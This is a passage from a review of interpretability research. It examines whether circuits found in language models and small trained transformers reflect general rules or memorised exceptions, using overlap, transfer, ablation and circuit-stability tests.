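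The causal evidence is also mixed. Setting the chosen units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in Gemma. Setting the chosen units to an average activation instead of zero lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. Some of the units that recur between halves may therefore respond to an error without affecting the model's preference.

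Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, keeping the grammar correct, and searched for units that responded to the change. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, while units for different types of agreement overlapped with one another by 15–23%. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But the agreement units overlapped even less with units for other kinds of grammar (6–8%) than with those that responded to a changed word, perhaps because the agreement and changed-word units both respond to a word that doesn't fit.

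## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

In the tests so far, circuits have mostly transferred to new words. Either the models apply general rules, or the tests can't detect memorisation. Experiments on pretrained models can't settle which is true, because nobody knows what these models have stored about each word. Small networks trained on artificial tasks can help, because a researcher can decide what the network has to memorise and then check where it does so.

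### Copying and memorising in one network

Makou and colleagues had found almost no dependence on word frequency in Pythia. To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads. Every prompt had one of two cues, then six different tokens, then one of those six again as a query. After the first cue, the model had to output the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. After the second, it had to ignore the six tokens and output the query's partner from a fixed random list, memorised in training.

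Copying works the same way for all 512 tokens in the vocabulary. The list of token pairs can only be memorised token by token, since knowing one token's partner doesn't help predict another's.

Seven models learned both tasks, with over 99% accuracy on held-out prompts. Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues ablated whole groups of components to check that the two tasks relied on different ones. In one model, ablating every attention head after the first layer reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the memorised answers at 100%. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers reduced accuracy on the memorised answers from 100% to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven models passed this check.

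They then ran the same search as in Pythia on these six models, three times for each cue. The results differed sharply from those for rare and common words:

- Circuits from repeated searches with the same cue had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different cues had an index of 0.21, when their sizes alone would give 0.14.
- Circuits scored 99.9% on their own cue and 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.
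- Edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. In Pythia, edges specific to one frequency band had helped other bands at least 81% as much as their own.

All six models met the criteria that Makou and colleagues had set in advance for detecting a difference. The search and transfer tests can therefore find separate circuits when they exist. They also distinguish tasks in Pythia, where circuits for sequence copying scored at most 17% on agreement in all five models and at most 2% in three of them.

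However, the control also suggests that a lexical split could miss memorisation. The circuit for the memorised list worked almost perfectly on new prompts, although it only recalls stored pairs. Its edges connect whole components, and the same MLP blocks store the partners of many tokens. A circuit found with half of the vocabulary would therefore probably work on the other half.

The repeated searches all used the same 512 tokens, so they don't test transfer to new words. Such a test would be easy to add and would show whether transfer can distinguish a rule from a lookup table. If the lookup circuit passed, a researcher would have to compare neurons inside the MLP blocks to tell the two apart.

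Makou and colleagues excluded the seventh model because its memorised answers also depended on attention. Excluding it is reasonable for a control that needs two separate mechanisms, but it removes the hardest case. They acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether their method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in pretrained models.

### When memorised answers use the rule's components

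*Reason to Rote* deals with this harder case. The researchers trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and to answer questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the correct one, so the model couldn't get any part of it by adding. It had to memorise the wrong sums while learning to add, and by the end of training it did both almost perfectly.

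The addition model learned the rule before it memorised the wrong labels. Early in training it gave the correct sum even for the examples with wrong labels, although it had never seen those correct sums. It began to switch to the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps, but it still computed the right ones in its earlier layers. When the researchers read off the model's prediction for the first digit after the third of its four layers, it was the correct digit about half of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. After the last layer it was nearly always the memorised one.

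The researchers estimated each edge's effect and used the estimates to extract one circuit from the memorised examples and another from new examples that the model had to solve. The two circuits overlapped substantially, and the circuit for solving often lay entirely inside the circuit for memorising.

This makes overlap a poor test for memorisation. Suppose applying a rule uses 60 edges, and recalling an exception uses the same 60 plus 40 more. The Jaccard index is 60/100, or 0.60. In four of the five Pythia models, repeated searches with the same words overlap less than this. A researcher who looked only at the overlap would conclude that the model uses one mechanism, although the extra 40 edges change the answer.

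A transfer test could also miss the difference if run in only one direction, so it is worth running both ways. The circuit found on memorised examples contains the edges that apply the rule, so it may also solve new examples, but the smaller circuit should fail on the memorised ones. For agreement, a researcher could find a circuit with regular nouns like "lawyer" and test it on nouns like "news", which looks plural but takes "is".

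Memorisation may not need the rule even though the two share edges, because the same components could do two unrelated jobs. The researchers tested this with the questions about people. To solve the one about Adam, the model has to work out that his mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. If it has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question, it could give that answer without identifying Drew. When the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person from the residual stream, the memorised answers also became much less probable, though the effect was smaller than on the solved ones. So the model retrieves memorised answers partly from the results of its reasoning.

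The difference between the rule and the exception is easier to see in single neurons. The correct sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, but one model had memorised 6108. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally activates for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this example fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the wrong answer, though its overall pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in later MLP layers, the model largely lost its memorised answers but could still add new numbers.

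A component circuit would include this neuron's MLP block both before and after memorisation, so it wouldn't show the change.

The comparison with grammar has limits. The wrong sums contradict the rule, so the model has to override it. The fact that "geese" is plural doesn't contradict the agreement rule, which needs that fact as input. Stored facts of this kind could therefore be even harder to separate from the rule than the wrong sums were.

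### A mechanism that matches positions

Researchers who understand a mechanism in enough detail can check directly whether it depends on particular words. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced such a mechanism in a small transformer that learns new functions from examples in its prompt. A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give "pink blue pink" as the result of "B S D". S therefore outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. For "A S B", the model should answer "blue red blue".

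The model solved 94% of 2,000 test prompts, none of which repeated a full combination of definitions from training. Its attention heads do this in three steps:

1. Label each colour in the example's result with the place of its symbol. "Pink" stands for D, which is third in "B S D", so its label is "third".
2. Label the colours in the question in the same way. B is third in "A S B", so the label of "blue" is also "third".
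3. Read the label of the first colour in the example's result, here "third". Attend to the colour with the same label in the question, which is "blue", and output it. Repeat for the next colour.

The model uses the colour's identity only when it outputs the word. It decides which colour to output by matching positions, so the same procedure works for any colours. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads also relied mainly on position, but they carried some information about the name.

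Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the places of A and B inside the second step. The main output head then attended to the other colour, as predicted, while randomly shuffling the places had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell to 76%. They attribute the remaining correct answers to other heads that do similar work. They also found the same kinds of heads in a model they trained with more layers and longer answers.

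This evidence explains why a word's identity shouldn't matter, which a transfer score alone can't do. But the task has only six colours and nine symbols, so the test prompts contain only new combinations of familiar tokens. The last step must turn the chosen colour into an output word, and the model might fail at this for a colour it had never seen.

The procedure also depends on the order of the symbols. When Tang and colleagues wrote the question as "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, because the model always treats the second symbol as the function. If they had changed only the symbols and colours, they could have wrongly concluded that the model recognises functions in general.

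### Different rules with the same test results

Handling new inputs correctly is evidence that a model applies some rule, but it doesn't show which one, because several rules can give the same answers on all the inputs tested.

In a simple sequence-copying task, Pythia-160M sees five words followed by a target, then later the same five words again, and it outputs the target 98.7% of the time. It could have learned to copy the word on either side of the first sequence, or only the word after it. When Makou and colleagues moved the target to just before the first sequence, accuracy dropped to zero, and the model output the word after the sequence in 94.2% of cases. Testing new words in the original prompts could not have revealed which rule the model had learned, because both rules give the same answer there whatever the words are.

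The same uncertainty affects simplified versions of a model. In 2023, Friedman and others trained transformers on artificial languages of nested brackets and on code completion. They simplified the models' internal representations, for example by reducing the number of dimensions, and compared the simplified versions with the originals. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new structures and deeper nesting. Sometimes only the original model generalised, and sometimes the simplified version did better than the original. A circuit is also a simplified version of a model, so it can match the model on the sentences used to find it and still predict the wrong behaviour when a clause is added.

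In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) found a part of a network that generalised much better than the whole network. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

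They then trained a mask that switches individual weights on or off, looking for a subnetwork that could handle each new structure. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Phrase modifies | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formula | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
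| Logical formula | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The search used sentences with the new structure, so this doesn't test whether a frozen circuit transfers to them. The results show that a trained network can contain parts that would solve a problem the whole network gets wrong. As with the name circuit that outperformed GPT-2 small, the high score doesn't reliably indicate what the whole model does.

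To find out what the subnetwork relied on, Kumon and Yanaka removed grammatical information from each layer so that a linear classifier could no longer recover it. Accuracy fell to almost zero when they removed all information about where phrases begin and end. The subnetwork for sentences with phrases that modify indirect objects lost less accuracy when they removed only the information about those phrases. They conclude that this subnetwork solves part of the task without building up the meaning from the sentence's structure.

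This conclusion holds only if the method removed the right information. Kumon and Yanaka count any solution that doesn't use their chosen grammatical features as non-compositional, so a structural rule based on some other feature would also be counted as non-compositional. They did check that the method leaves unrelated information mostly intact, and it only slightly reduced accuracy at translating individual words. The results are good evidence that a network with 91% accuracy on a new structure may not be using the grammatical rule a linguist would expect.

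The training data affected which solution the model used. Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses modify direct and indirect objects, and the whole model's accuracy on prepositional phrases after indirect objects rose by about 40%. Most of this gain disappeared when they removed the information about those phrases, so the added sentences seem to have made the model rely more on the intended structure.

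### Circuit stability as a predictor

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model generalises better if it uses a similar circuit for every version of a task. To avoid choosing a cut-off for which edges belong, Sun gives each edge e a value:

c(e) = average over examples of [score without e − score of the intact model]

Sun ranks the edges by this value for each version of the task. The circuit's stability is the average correlation between the rankings for different versions, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical.

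Sun compared Gemma 2 2B's circuits for 64 versions of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. The circuits formed about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from problems with a longer second number. When the model added a six-digit number and a two-digit number, it got 70% right if the six-digit number came first, but 47% if the two-digit number did. A model with one general procedure for addition should do equally well in either order.

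Circuit stability is informative only if the researcher already knows which inputs require the same procedure. In logical expressions with only "not", adding brackets never changes the answer, yet phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy was 40% lower with them. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so Sun expects a good model to treat the two forms differently.

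Sun also found that both stability and accuracy rose when two larger models wrote out their reasoning before judging statements about sport. But all of this evidence is correlational, because Sun did not change a circuit's stability directly to see whether generalisation improved. Sun calls the causal link between unstable circuits and failures at addition only potential. The stability measure may also be noisy, because it ranks more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B and gives the order of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of important ones.

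The network trained to copy and memorise shows that a stable circuit doesn't necessarily generalise. Circuits for its memorised list worked almost perfectly across repeated searches, so the model was using a consistent mechanism. But the list was random, so that mechanism could never give the right partner for a token the model hadn't memorised.
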